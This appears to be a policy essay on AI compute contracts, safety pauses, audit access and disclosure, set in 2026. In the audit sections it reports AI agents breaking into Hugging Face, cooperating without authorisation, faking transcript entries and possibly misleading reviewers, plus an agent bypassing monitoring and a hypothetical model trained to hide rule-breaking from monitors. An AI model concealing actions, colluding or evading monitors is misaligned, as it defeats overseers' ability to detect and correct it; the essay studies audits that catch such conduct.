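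SpaceX and Anthropic depend on each other. SpaceX can't easily move a data centre, and a single customer, reportedly Anthropic, provided 34.5% of its revenue in the third quarter of 2026. Whether either company can exploit the other depends on how quickly each can find a replacement. Suppose the capacity is worth $5 billion a month to Anthropic, another customer would pay SpaceX $3.5 billion, and Anthropic needs nine months to find an alternative. If SpaceX terminated with three months' notice, Anthropic would be without the capacity for six months. If the companies instead agreed on the midpoint price of $4.25 billion a month for those six months, Anthropic would pay $750 million a month above the market price, or $4.5 billion extra in total.

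In this example, Anthropic would reject a doubled price of $6.2 billion, because the capacity is not worth that much to it. Palihapitiya's forecast would therefore come true only if there were a severe shortage as well as a short notice period.

A good-faith claim against such a price increase would probably fail. SpaceX told investors that the structure of the deal let it take capacity back for its own projects, and Musk said publicly that this might happen. Anthropic could hardly argue that SpaceX had given up an opportunity it had openly kept. Musk also promised a "reasonable off-ramp" in a post on X, but that is a weak basis for a legal claim when the written contract provides for 90 days' notice. By mid-November, Infobae had found no report that either company had given notice.

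### Ways to narrow the power

A contract can let a provider act to stop real harm and still limit how it does so. The first thing to check is whether each limit also applies to the provider's right to terminate without cause, because otherwise the provider can avoid the limit by using that right.

| Device | What it prevents | Effect on a separate free exit |
|---|---|---|
| Written reasons | Changing the explanation later | None unless the contract limits the permitted reasons |
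| Notice and time to cure | Termination over a fault the developer can fix | None |
| Suspension before termination | A permanent response to a temporary problem | None |
| Outside decision-maker | The provider judging its own case | None unless the exit needs approval |
| Transition period | A sudden loss of capacity | Applies if the exit requires the longer notice |
| A cost for using the power | Profiting from a false alarm | Applies if leaving triggers the payment |

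Written reasons take little effort to produce and make the other limits on the provider's power more useful. A provider that must describe the harm and attach its evidence within a day cannot easily invent a better reason during a lawsuit. The reasons may reveal how an attack worked, so the parties should keep them confidential at first.

Giving a developer time to fix a breach is suitable for a fault such as a missing security update, but it can be dangerous if the developer may keep running the model in the meantime. SpaceX's agreement with Google gives SpaceX a month's grace if it misses a delivery date, after which Google may terminate or take fewer chips at a proportionally lower fee, Cape Fear Advisors report. A similar partial remedy would suit a safety clause. The provider could isolate only the servers running a harmful model, though it would need the developer's help to identify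 them.

An expert panel, like those used for capability triggers, can rule on whether the danger was real. A ruling takes time, so the provider should be able to suspend first and defend its decision afterwards.

A transition period does the most to prevent hold-up. In the example above, extending the notice period from three months to six would halve the extra cost to Anthropic, to $2.25 billion, and extending it to nine would eliminate the extra cost. But the provider would have to wait longer to use the capacity itself, and would probably charge more for the contract. A longer notice period should not delay an emergency suspension.

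Charging the provider for a false alarm can also deter honest warnings. If a false alarm would earn the provider $1 billion and an expert detects it 80% of the time, the charge must exceed $1.25 billion to make lying unprofitable. But suppose an honest provider is 60% sure that a model is dangerous, and the expert is right 80% of the time whether or not it is. The expert would rule against the provider 44% of the time, so with a $1.25 billion charge, the provider would expect to pay $550 million for raising the alarm. It might stay silent, because most of the harm it could prevent would fall on other people.

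The parties could instead require the provider to hand over whatever it earns by reselling the suspended capacity. This removes the profit from resale without punishing an honest mistake. It would not deter a provider that benefits when a competitor is offline, so a provider with its own AI models should also have to pay if an expert finds that it acted without reasonable evidence.

A contract could combine these devices as follows:

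- The provider may isolate a model immediately if it reasonably believes that the model is causing or about to cause serious physical harm or a major security breach. It must give written reasons and its evidence within 24 hours.
- A named expert decides within fourteen days whether the isolation should continue. The provider hands over anything it earns from the capacity in the meantime.
- The provider may terminate for safety reasons only if the expert confirms the danger and the developer fails to remove it within thirty days.
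- Either party may leave for any other reason on nine months' notice.

In the hospital case, the provider could act on the first day without having to prove harm to humanity. It would have to give nine months' notice if it only wanted a better price.

These terms still let the provider decide whether to act, and it may prefer to do nothing. Isolating the model of a customer that supplies a third of the provider's revenue would be expensive, and the provider might not be liable for the harm if it did nothing. The contract could therefore require the provider to isolate the model once the developer's evaluator has found a serious danger and the expert has confirmed the finding.

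## Payment commitments and the cost of a safety pause

A developer may also choose to stop using computing capacity, for example to fix a security weakness before it trains a more capable model. Under most of its large compute agreements, Anthropic would have to keep paying during such a pause. Those payment terms solve a commercial problem, so anyone who wants to make pauses cheaper has to solve it another way.

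### Why both sides want long commitments

The problem is hold-up, which means demanding better terms from a party that has already made investments it cannot easily move. Suppose a data centre costs a provider $10 billion to build and is worth $14 billion to the one developer it suits, but only $4 billion to anyone else. The two agree on a price of $12 billion but sign nothing binding. Once the building is finished, the developer offers less. If they split the $10 billion difference between the two values equally, the provider gets $5 billion on top of the $4 billion it could get elsewhere, or $9 billion in total. A provider that foresees this $1 billion loss will not build, although the project would have created $4 billion of value.

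Developers are also exposed, because switching providers is difficult. Google and Amazon design their own AI chips (TPUs and Trainium), and developers have to adapt their software to each. Anthropic states in its prospectus that moving its work to other providers would be "costly, time-consuming" and could make its computing less efficient, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft* (2026). Without a fixed price, a provider could raise its charges by almost as much as switching would cost the developer.

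The economist Oliver Williamson observed that a buyer with many possible suppliers before signing may have only one afterwards, once each side has invested in the other. Each renewal of a short contract then gives either side a chance to hold up the other for better terms, so he expected such parties to sign long contracts or merge. Paul Joskow's 1987 study of American coal contracts supports this, finding that power plants built beside a mine signed much longer contracts than plants that could buy from several mines.

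Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart, in *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership* (1986), reasoned that even a long contract leaves something out, and the owner of an asset decides whatever the contract doesn't cover. Mint reports that Amazon uses its Rainier data centre campus only to train and run Anthropic's models. If a better cooling system appeared and the contract did not mention upgrades, Amazon, as owner, could ask for more money to install it. Anthropic would then have less reason to adapt its software to the site. If Anthropic owned the campus, Amazon would have less reason to improve it. Grossman and Hart concluded that the party whose investment matters more should own the asset.

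Anthropic is moving towards dedicated data centres and chips that it leases directly, according to CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*. This gives it more control but also more of the cost when chips are idle.

A take-or-pay term deals with hold-up by the buyer without a change of ownership. If the developer in the example owes $12 billion whether or not it uses the data centre, it gains nothing by threatening to walk away.

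### What Anthropic has promised to pay

Anthropic disclosed its main commitments in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the public prospectus for its share sale, filed on 26 October. The table takes the amounts, dates and exit terms from Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). The monthly averages spread each minimum evenly over its period, but actual payments will start lower and rise as providers deliver capacity.

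| Provider | Minimum spending | Period | Monthly average | When Anthropic may leave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | $114.5 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | $1.30 billion | Google's uncured material breach |
| Amazon | $110 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | $0.92 billion | Amazon's uncured material breach |
| Microsoft | $44.9 billion | November 2026 to May 2033 | $0.57 billion | Microsoft's uncured material breach, or capacity it fails to deliver |

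CNA reported that Anthropic wrote, in an earlier draft that Reuters saw, "If our actual spend falls short, we must pay Google the difference." Amazon's agreement has a similar term.

An uncured material breach is a serious failure that the provider does not fix after notice. A developer's decision to pause is not a failure by the provider, so the developer cannot end the contract on that ground. Contracts also often excuse a party for events outside its control, such as a government order, but a voluntary pause is within the developer's control. Anthropic might be able to end the contract if the provider had caused the pause, for example by leaving a data centre less secure than promised and then not fixing the problem.

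Besides these minimums, Anthropic has $161.2 billion of equipment leases with Broadcom, which neither side can cancel unless the other defaults. By November, its commitments for computing and infrastructure totaled about $900.9 billion, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Share Price* (2026). Some of the agreements are conditional, so Anthropic may spend less, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues, existential risks* (2026). The SpaceX agreements, with their 90-day exit, are the main exception to these narrow cancellation terms.

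### Suppliers that are also investors and competitors

The three cloud companies are Anthropic's investors, customers and competitors, and they also distribute its models. Sales through their platforms brought in 48% of its revenue in the first half of 2026. They collect customers' payments, keep a fee and pass on the rest, so they can see Anthropic's prices and commercial terms. Anthropic warned in the draft prospectus that its reliance on so few partners could create conflicts of interest and "adversely affect our access to compute", according to Business Standard's *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026).

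If Anthropic paused training, Google would still collect its minimum payments as a supplier. It might lose some sales fees, and its stake in Anthropic, at least 6.6% by Bloomberg's calculation, could fall in value. But Google would also gain time to improve its competing Gemini models. A provider with these mixed interests might agree to a pause for the wrong reasons, or refuse one that was justified.

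The investors cannot vote to stop a pause. Amazon's shares carry no votes, and Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the holders of its non-voting shares as mainly strategic business partners. Their influence comes from the conditions on their funding. Mint reports that Amazon will provide up to $15 billion in instalments that depend on Anthropic reaching milestones for computing capacity. According to Hindustan Times, Google has committed a further $20 billion tied to performance targets. A pause long enough to make Anthropic miss those milestones and targets could delay up to $35 billion of funding.

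### What a month's halt would cost

The minimum payment under the Google contract averages $1.3 billion a month over 88 months. Tom's Hardware estimates that at least 66% of Anthropic's spending on computing in the first half of 2026 went to training, research and internal use. If the same share applies to Google's capacity, stopping all of that work for a month would idle about $0.86 billion of computing there, and about $1.8 billion across the three contracts in the table.

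Under take-or-pay, Anthropic owes the same amount whether or not it pauses, so a pause neither raises nor lowers its bill. A developer that paid only for what it used would save $0.86 billion by stopping, which would offset part of the pause's other costs.

The estimate is too high if Anthropic can use the chips for something else. It runs its computing as "a single, shared resource across all workloads" and says that customers have consistently wanted more than it could supply. In the third quarter, it bought $5 billion of extra short-term capacity (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). That is almost $1.7 billion a month, about twice the value of the idle Google capacity. If the idle chips could do the same work, and Anthropic could cut its short-term purchases quickly enough, a month's halt in training would have left no capacity unused.

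Safety research could also use some of the chips, but probably not many. In a sample week in July, safety research took 6% of the computing power Anthropic devoted to AI research and development, according to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks* (2026). At that share, doubling safety research for a month would use only about $50 million of the $0.86 billion.

Anthropic may also be able to make up the shortfall later. If the minimum applies only to spending over the whole term, $0.86 billion is less than 1% of the total, and Anthropic could make it up within a year by spending 5.5% more each month. This costs nothing if Anthropic wants the extra capacity by then. Yearly minimums would leave less time to catch up, particularly after a halt in the last month of a year. The accounts by CNA, Mint and Tom's Hardware mention no yearly minimums.

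Losing ground to competitors could cost more than the idle chips. More than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the latest quarter came from models less than six months old, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. Its annualised revenue rose from $71 billion to $81 billion during October, so it was taking in about $0.83 billion more per month at the end of October than at the start. If a one-month pause delayed all later growth by a month and growth continued at that pace, Anthropic would lose about $5 billion in revenue over six months. The true loss would probably be smaller, because its existing models would keep attracting customers.

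Anthropic can afford a short safety pause. It held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, according to the blog thezvi's reading of the prospectus. It then sold about 1.1 billion new shares at $83 each in a public offering that closed on 20 November (Anthropic, 2026), raising roughly $92 billion before fees.

During a long halt, however, other uses for the chips would run out as Anthropic's models aged and customers left. The three cloud minimums and the Broadcom leases average about $66 billion a year once all the capacity is available. If 66% of that stood idle for a year, Anthropic would pay about $43 billion for unused capacity, more than half of its annualised revenue in October.

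As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must balance its stockholders' financial interests against the responsible development of AI, so its directors may accept such a cost. But this duty does not reduce what the company owes Google. In thezvi's interpretation, Anthropic will slow development only as part of an industry-wide effort. Such an effort would remove most of the competitive loss, but every developer would still have to make its payments.

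### Anthropic's delay in 2026

Anthropic disclosed in the prospectus that it had delayed pre-training a new base model for more than a month, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*. Pre-training is the first and usually largest stage of training, in which a model learns from a very large amount of text. The company wanted better protection against theft of its intellectual property and the model's weights, which are the numbers needed to run a copy.

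Anthropic also reported a narrower pause. During cybersecurity tests, four of its models reached real computer systems because an error had left the test environment connected to the internet. Anthropic then suspended some of its tests of unreleased models and stopped using the riskier environments for reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success.

Anthropic warned investors that pauses could delay revenue and leave it behind competitors, but press accounts of the prospectus don't give a cost for either effect. The $567 million operating loss in the third quarter is poor evidence of the cost of a pause, since Rijo attributes the loss to short-term computing. Many of the chips intended for the delayed model were probably used for other work. The $0.86 billion estimate assumes a halt to all training and research on Google's capacity, whereas Anthropic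 delayed one model and restricted one kind of training.

### Terms that would make a pause cheaper

None of the terms reported from the prospectus excuses payment during a safety pause. The nine agreements listed by Tom's Hardware include exits for breach, default, late delivery and a missing building lease, as well as a notice period in the SpaceX agreement, but no exit for safety reasons. The signed contracts could contain other terms that Anthropic did not summarise for investors.

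Under natural gas contracts, a buyer that pays for gas it does not take can often collect the same amount later without paying again. A compute agreement could likewise let the developer make up the capacity it paid for but did not use during a pause. The provider would need spare chips then, so it might limit how much the developer could claim in any one month.

Deferring the payment itself helps a developer that is short of cash more. If Anthropic could pay the $0.86 billion a year later at 8% interest, it would owe about $70 million more, and Google would be no worse off as long as Anthropic eventually paid.

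The parties could also extend the contract by the length of the pause. This works well for a minimum expressed in dollars, because the developer can spend the money on whatever chips the provider then offers, but badly for a lease of particular equipment, which loses value as computing power gets cheaper. If computing power becomes 20% cheaper each year, chips that cost $0.86 billion a month to use today would be worth about $0.18 billion a month after seven years.

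Under a resale right, other customers use the capacity and the developer gets credit for what they pay. If they pay 60% of the contract price, Anthropic's bill for the month falls from $0.86 billion to $0.34 billion. American courts will not usually add this credit if the contract omits it. In *Universal Resources v. Panhandle Eastern* (1987), a federal appeals court treated paying under a take-or-pay clause as one of two ways to perform the contract, not as compensation for a breach. After an ordinary breach, a seller generally cannot recover losses that it could have avoided by finding another buyer. Without a breach, a provider might collect the shortfall from the developer and also sell the unused capacity.

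Reselling computing capacity can defeat the purpose of a pause if the buyer uses the chips to train an equally dangerous model. The parties can restrict the buyer to running finished models or to work unrelated to AI, though the capacity would then probably sell for less.

An outside certificate would confirm that a pause was for safety, and an embedded evaluator could check whether a specific finding justified it. The provider should receive the certificate and the dates but not the finding, because the provider may be a competitor and the finding could reveal how the next model works. Even from the dates, Google would learn that a competing model was late. Antitrust authorities are already examining these partnerships, and they might also be interested in a clause under which Google forgave payments because a competitor had stopped developing a product.

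### Pauses claimed when demand is weak

If a contract cancelled payments whenever the developer mentioned safety, a developer with too few customers could call its problem a safety pause. Anthropic has reason to worry about weak demand. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* explains that the company's revenue depends mostly on how much customers use its models, while many of its infrastructure costs are fixed. Take-or-pay places the risk of weak demand on the developer. The cancellation clause would return that risk to the provider, along with the danger of hold-up.

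A pause clause should allow relief when demand is weak, because that is when an honest pause costs a developer the most. When demand is strong, the developer can use its idle chips to serve customers and hardly needs the clause. But weak demand is also when a developer is most tempted to make a false safety claim, so the evaluator has to look at evidence other than sales.

It could check whether staff recorded the danger before sales fell, and whether the developer had scheduled a training run for the period. Otherwise the developer could claim relief for a gap between runs. The developer should also have to stop the same training with every provider. This would discourage false claims, because stopping would delay the new models that are its best way to win customers back.

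The parties can also make it matter less whether the evaluator is right. They could agree on these terms:

- The developer may claim relief for up to two months of training capacity a year, if it stops the training concerned everywhere and buys no replacement capacity.
- It pays the normal amount to a neutral third party until an evaluator decides, within fourteen days, whether a safety or security finding justifies the pause.
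- If the evaluator certifies the pause, the third party returns the money. The provider resells the capacity under the agreed limits and credits the developer with the proceeds.
- The developer pays the remainder a year later with 8% interest.
- If the evaluator refuses, the provider receives the full payment at once.

If Google resold the capacity at 60% of the contract price, a certified month would cost Anthropic about $0.37 billion including interest, instead of $0.86 billion. Google would recover the rest from the new customers, so it would lose little even if the evaluator had believed a false claim. If resale prices fell because the whole market was weak, Anthropic would receive a smaller credit and still bear most of the loss. The objection is therefore a strong reason not to forgive the payments, but a much weaker reason to reject these terms. The provider would still risk the developer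 going bankrupt before the year ends, so it could refuse deferral to a developer that had already missed payments, or ask for security on the deferred amount.

The parties might still want the provider to forgive the $0.34 billion that resale does not cover, since a safety pause mainly protects people outside the contract. If the developer had an even chance each year of needing a one-month pause, forgiveness would cost the provider an average of about $0.17 billion a year, or 1.1% of Google's average yearly minimum, which the provider could add to its price. If false claims tripled the number of pauses, all developers, including honest ones, would pay a surcharge of about 3.3%.

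Those prices assume that one developer pauses while others go on buying. If several large developers paused training at the same time, they would all release capacity, and resale might bring in very little. Deferral and extension would still work, because neither depends on finding another customer. But providers often borrow to buy chips and build data centres. Anthropic has warned that its capacity could arrive late or cost more if the providers' financing failed (The Business Times, *Anthropic prices blockbuster IPO at US$83 a share*, 2026). Providers would therefore need their lenders to accept later payments before they could offer the same relief to every customer.

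## The access, time and computing capacity an audit needs

An evaluator with fourteen days to certify a safety pause has to see the finding that led to the pause, the model concerned and the relevant records. This access is the main thing evaluators get from an audit agreement, but they often learn what they need to see only after they have started looking.

### What OpenAI gave the Hugging Face reviewers

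On 29 July 2026, OpenAI agreed with METR and Redwood Research on seven questions about the Hugging Face break-in, including which models took part and whether they concealed their actions. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the access that followed. OpenAI first gave the three reviewers about 285 transcripts, which it had chosen by searching for signs of the attack. Each transcript recorded one AI agent's actions and reasoning. After the reviewers pointed out gaps, OpenAI provided an overlapping set of 1,196 transcripts from agents that had used their main message board.

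The reviewers had thought "PHASEONE" was a stage in one of the agents' joint projects. During their last visit, they also learned that it usually meant a particular agent that organised much of the work. Nobody could have put that agent's records on an access list before the review began.

| Subject | What the reviewers had | What they lacked |
|---|---|---|
| Models | GPT-5.6 Sol, including a version without its usual safeguards | The main model in the attack, which OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted |
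| Records | About 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million message-board entries | Direct access to infrastructure data, and exact times for most actions |
| Scope | The seven agreed questions | How the behaviour arose in training, how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, and its planned fixes |
| Computing | About $400,000 of free model use | The highest processing speed, until the last visit |

The reviewers also spoke with nine OpenAI researchers, partly to find out how the company had assembled the data. The reviewers estimated that they had seen a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the message board. At least 7% of the transcripts contained entries that agents had faked, although the fakes they found were small experiments and easy to spot.

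Time was a tighter limit. The Decoder reports that METR had earlier called for investigations that trace misbehaviour to particular training runs, and had acknowledged that a full investigation could take weeks or months. At OpenAI, the reviewers had six days to review over a thousand transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. They left most of the reading to copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the agents' unauthorised cooperation. METR caught several errors in this analysis, expected that others remained, and could not rule out that the model had misled the reviewers. More computing capacity would have produced more analysis, but people would still have needed time to check it.

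### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, which link an auditor's access and time to how much confidence its conclusions warrant. Their cost estimates are very uncertain.

| Level and rough cost | Time | Main access | What the auditor can find | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited: $300,000–$600,000 | Weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of one system, some internal documents, key staff | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal | Undisclosed systems, gaps between documents and practice |
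| 2, moderate: $1 million or more | Months | Some model internals, samples of training logs, computing records, staff from several teams | Careless practice, selective reporting of test results | Hidden training runs, sophisticated fraud |
| 3, high: several million dollars a year | Several years | All models and training data, any process or decision | Most concealment, large undisclosed training runs | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself |
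| 4, very high: several million dollars a year | Continuous | Tamper-evident records, hardware inspections, visits at short notice | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion |

A January 2026 paper recommended level 1 as the minimum for frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. It described level 3 as very difficult at the time and level 4 as infeasible.

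A level 1 audit can be accurate about the system examined but still mislead people about the company. For example, a developer may have a well-protected public chatbot and an internal model with far wider permissions. At level 2, auditors look at more of the company and check that the model they tested is the one customers use.

Naming a level in a contract is quicker than listing every kind of access, but a review may not fit any level exactly. The Hugging Face reviewers had less time than level 1 normally provides, yet they read incident records that belong to level 2. Model use alone cost about as much as Brundage and colleagues expect for an entire level 1 audit. A contract that names a level should therefore also state the number of days, the records and the computing budget.

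### When a developer refuses access

An auditor draws an adverse inference when it treats a developer's unjustified refusal as evidence against the developer. Brundage and colleagues recommend this, along with a fair way to arbitrate disagreements. They cite financial auditing standards as precedent, but those standards are milder. A financial auditor that cannot get enough evidence qualifies its opinion or declines to give one, and need not conclude that the missing evidence is unfavorable.

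Suppose 20% of developers have a serious fault in their records, and each would lose $10 million in business if an auditor found it. If refusing access costs nothing, every developer with a fault will refuse. Now suppose auditors report refusals, and 10% of the developers without a fault also refuse, to protect trade secrets. About 71% of the developers that refuse then have a fault. If customers infer this from a refusal, refusing costs a developer about $7.1 million, so hiding a fault saves only $2.9 million.

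The inference is much weaker if honest developers often refuse. If half of them did, only a third of refusals would come from developers hiding a fault, and hiding one would save a developer $6.7 million. A secure way to show sensitive records makes adverse inference more effective, because honest developers then have fewer reasons to refuse.

The auditor also has to judge whether a refusal is justified. Charnock and colleagues recommend that developers provide any further information an evaluator requests or give a specific reason for refusing. An outside expert can check a claim that a file would reveal an unfixed security flaw, whereas "this is commercially sensitive" could apply to almost anything inside the company.

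### Whether data or computing power can replace access

A developer that does not want to open its model to an evaluator might offer more queries or a larger computing budget instead. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, tested how far such substitutes work. For each of three audit tasks, they trained a probe, a small neural network that makes the auditor's judgement from whatever information it receives. They varied three things:

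- access, from the model's output alone, through the scores or probabilities behind it, to the model's hidden layers, which hold its intermediate calculations
- data, meaning the number of queries or transcripts
- compute, meaning the number of adjustable values, or parameters, in the probe

The researchers ran every combination of resources 64 times and looked for combinations that gave equally good results. Where these exist, an auditor can trade one resource for another.

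In the first task, the probe estimated how differently a model treated two groups of people on average. In the second, it had to detect when a developer had secretly replaced the model's answer to a query with its answer to a different query. The researchers trained small classifiers for both tasks, 1,650 for the first and 1,500 for the second. The third task was to detect lies by four openly available language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters.

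The table gives the first task's results as changes in average error. For the other two tasks, it gives the chance that the probe assigns a higher suspicion score to a random dishonest answer than to a random honest one, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Task | Deeper access | More data | Larger probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unequal treatment | Cuts error by 0.01–0.03 | Cuts error by 0.04–0.10 if the probe is large enough | Cuts error by 0.02–0.10 |
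| Replaced answers | Score adds 0.08, layer nearest the output 0.06, layer nearest the input 0.05 | Helps up to about 100 queries per model | Rarely helps |
| Lies | Layer nearest the output adds 0.13, each further layer 0.01 or less | Adds 0.17 without hidden layers, 0.06 with them | Adds at most 0.035 with the most data |

Unequal treatment shows up in a model's outputs, so an auditor mainly needs enough of them to detect it. But a replaced answer looks like a normal one, and a probe given only outputs did no better than guessing, however much data it had.

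For lies, more data partly made up for having no access to hidden layers. With 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layers, the probe scored 0.90 on average, slightly below the 0.92 it reached with 100 transcripts and one hidden layer. With 3,000 transcripts and one hidden layer, it scored 0.98. Mistral was an exception, because more data could make up for the missing layers and deeper layers kept helping.

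The researchers had trained the probes on models instructed to deceive, and these scores fell sharply on other kinds of lies. With full access and the most data, the probes averaged 0.99 on instructed lies but only 0.67 on others, such as falsely denying knowledge to a user who had stated a harmful intent. More data often made the drop worse, probably because the probes learned details specific to instructed lies.

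Goyal and colleagues caution that three tasks cannot represent all audits and that better methods might achieve more with the same resources. Two of the tasks used models far simpler than a commercial chatbot. The researchers also knew the correct answers and used them to train the probes, but a real auditor may have no confirmed lies to train probes on. The study is good evidence that the value of access depends on the claim being tested, but contracts should not include its exact exchange rates.

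### What a promise of computing capacity should cover

The study's small gains from compute are not a good reason for a developer to give evaluators little computing capacity, because the study looked only at the size of the auditor's probe. Even the largest probe had about 200,000 parameters, few enough to train on an ordinary laptop. At OpenAI, METR used credits to run a large model over a huge set of records, which the study did not test.

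An evaluator also needs to process those records quickly. At METR's request, OpenAI raised METR's limit from 40 million tokens a minute to 180 million and finally 400 million. If 1,300 transcripts averaged 5 million tokens, reading all of them once would take about 2 hours 40 minutes at the lowest limit and 16 minutes at the highest. Eight searches of the full set would take nearly 22 hours at the lowest limit and just over 2 hours at the highest. To save time, the reviewers ran many of their early searches on only 10 to 30 of the first 285 transcripts. If three of those 285 had shown a rare behaviour, a random sample of 30 would have had a 72% chance of missing all three.

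A clause on computing capacity should therefore state a budget, a minimum speed and the models the evaluator may use for analysis. The choice of models matters because safety filters interfered with the reviewers' work on hacking records until OpenAI let them use GPT-5.6 Sol without those filters.

The clause should also set the budget separately from access to the model's internals. An evaluator checking for unequal treatment could reasonably accept more queries instead of access to hidden layers, but one checking whether the developer reports its model's real answers could not. To test a claim about lying, the evaluator could start with the layer nearest the output, which reveals less of the developer's technology, and ask for more access if the results were poor.

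### Employee-level access and its security rules

Charnock and colleagues recommend giving embedded evaluators the same access as internal risk assessors or senior researchers who study whether models behave as intended. This includes access to infrastructure, staff and documents, so evaluators can check one source against another. For example, a company may report that its monitoring system catches most attacks, while its test records show that it tried only weak ones.

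Equal access is an open-ended standard, but an arbitrator can apply it fairly easily by checking what the company's own risk assessors may open. Its weakness is that the developer decides what those assessors may open. OpenAI told the Hugging Face reviewers that its own researchers could not use the deactivated model either. Restricting a model that had attacked another company was sensible and treated both groups equally, but it deprived the reviewers of important evidence. Equal access therefore works better as a minimum than as an upper limit.

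In return, Charnock and colleagues suggest security rules such as background checks, company laptops, two-factor login, activity logs and limits on copying. The developer can risk showing evaluators more material if they cannot take it out of the building. American courts use a similar arrangement in patent cases, where one side inspects the other's source code on a secured computer and takes no copies away.

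Some of these rules can hinder the audit. Under "least privilege", people may open only what their assigned task requires, which makes it difficult to follow up an unexpected finding. Activity logs show the developer what the evaluator is looking at, whereas Brundage and colleagues want test environments that stop a developer from watching the tests and preparing for them. The parties could have a separate security team hold the logs and open them only if it suspects a breach. They could also let evaluators keep their notes in a sealed store on site, so that the developer knows where the notes are but cannot read them.

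### A model access clause

The following clause combines fixed minimums with an open standard and a quick way to settle disputes. The numbers are illustrative, though the computing terms are close to what the Hugging Face reviewers used.

- For each model under review, the evaluator gets at least 20 working days and interviews with ten employees of its choice.
- It may test the version the developer plans to release, a version from midway through training and a version without safeguards.
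- The developer provides $500,000 of model use for testing and analysis, at a speed of at least 200 million tokens a minute.
- Beyond these minimums, the evaluator may see whatever is reasonably needed to test the stated claim. The developer must keep all records relevant to that claim until the review ends.
- Within two working days of a request, the developer grants it or gives a specific written reason and offers an alternative.
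- If the evaluator rejects the alternative, a named expert who may inspect the material decides within three more working days. If the expert finds the request reasonable, the review lasts longer by the number of days lost, and the developer may not release the model before it ends.
- If the developer does not follow the decision, the evaluator may treat this as evidence against the claim.

With the minimums, the evaluator doesn't have to argue for basic access. The developer also knows what to budget for, although the standard can still increase the cost.

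### A request for training records halfway through

Suppose a developer claims that its new model does not hide rule-breaking from the company's monitoring system. The evaluator finds that a version from midway through training mentioned the monitors in 15% of runs, while the version planned for release did so in only 1%. Training may have stopped the model from taking the monitors into account, or it may have taught the model not to mention them. Charnock and colleagues warn that tests of a finished model can miss the second possibility.

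On day 10, the evaluator asks for the records of all 1,000 exercises from the later part of training, including what each one rewarded. It did not ask for them at signing because it had no reason to suspect that stage. On day 12, the developer refuses because the exercises would reveal its training methods to a competitor. It offers a written summary instead.

If the contract had contained only the fixed minimums, the refusal would have been allowed and the evaluator would have had to leave the question open. Under the full clause, the expert has until day 15 to decide three things:

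- **Whether the records bear on the claim.** They do, because they could show whether the developer rewarded the model for keeping quiet about the monitors.
- **Whether the evaluator could learn the same thing another way.** The summary is not enough, because it is the developer's own account of the training under review.
- **Whether a smaller request would do.** It probably would. Charnock and colleagues point out that training data of this kind is sensitive mainly in bulk.

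The expert could order the developer to show the evaluator 100 exercises on a company computer. If 20 of the 1,000 exercises rewarded concealment, a random sample of 100 would include at least one of them about 88% of the time. A sample of 30 would include one only 46% of the time, so the expert should set the sample size as well as approve the use of a sample. The evaluator should draw the sample, because a developer that chose the exercises could leave out the damaging ones.

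The dispute moves the end of the review from day 20 to day 25. The developer would have lost no time if it had offered the sample on day 10, so the clause gives it a reason to make a serious offer early. An evaluator that makes an unreasonable request gains no extra days but can still take up the developer's staff time. The parties could require the loser of a dispute to pay the expert's fee.

If the developer replies that it has deleted the records, it would be admitting that it broke its duty to keep them, and the evaluator could treat the deletion like a refusal. For a dangerous model, the developer could meet this duty by storing an encrypted copy, and the expert could decide whether anyone may run the model in isolation.

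The evaluator can still request only records it knows exist, so the developer should provide a list of its main types of training, testing and incident records on the first day. The evaluator should hold some of its ten interviews early enough to ask what is missing from the list.

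## Who controls what the evaluator publishes

Once an evaluator has seen a developer's records, the two have to agree on how much of what it learned may become public. Developers often have good reason to withhold the facts that show how dangerous a model is. People judging Anthropic's safety would want to know about the software setting that let an AI agent bypass its monitoring, but so would people trying to evade that monitoring. A description of how a company trains its models can explain a fault but also help a competitor.

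The developer usually knows best what harm a disclosure would do, but it also benefits when its own failings go unreported. If it alone decides what counts as secret, it can keep bad news out of a report by calling it secret. If the evaluator decides instead, it has less reason to be careful, because the developer bears most of the loss when a secret gets out.

### What METR may publish about Anthropic

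Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on 15 October 2026. According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), six METR researchers received company computers, office space and internal tools equivalent to those of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic's employees may share information with them as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk, the risk that a model pursues goals its developer did not intend. The exceptions are customer data, legally privileged communications and details of model architecture.

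METR decides what to publish about Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices. Anthropic cannot veto a report, but it can require METR to redact information in narrow, predefined categories. METR may tell readers about the redactions and say whether it thinks they were justified, as long as it does not reveal what it removed.

Press accounts differ on how the three excluded subjects are restricted. Reuters describes them as off limits to METR, while CNA and UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* describe them as material that Anthropic can have removed from METR's reports. This matters because an evaluator that can see a fact but not publish it can still use it to reach a conclusion.

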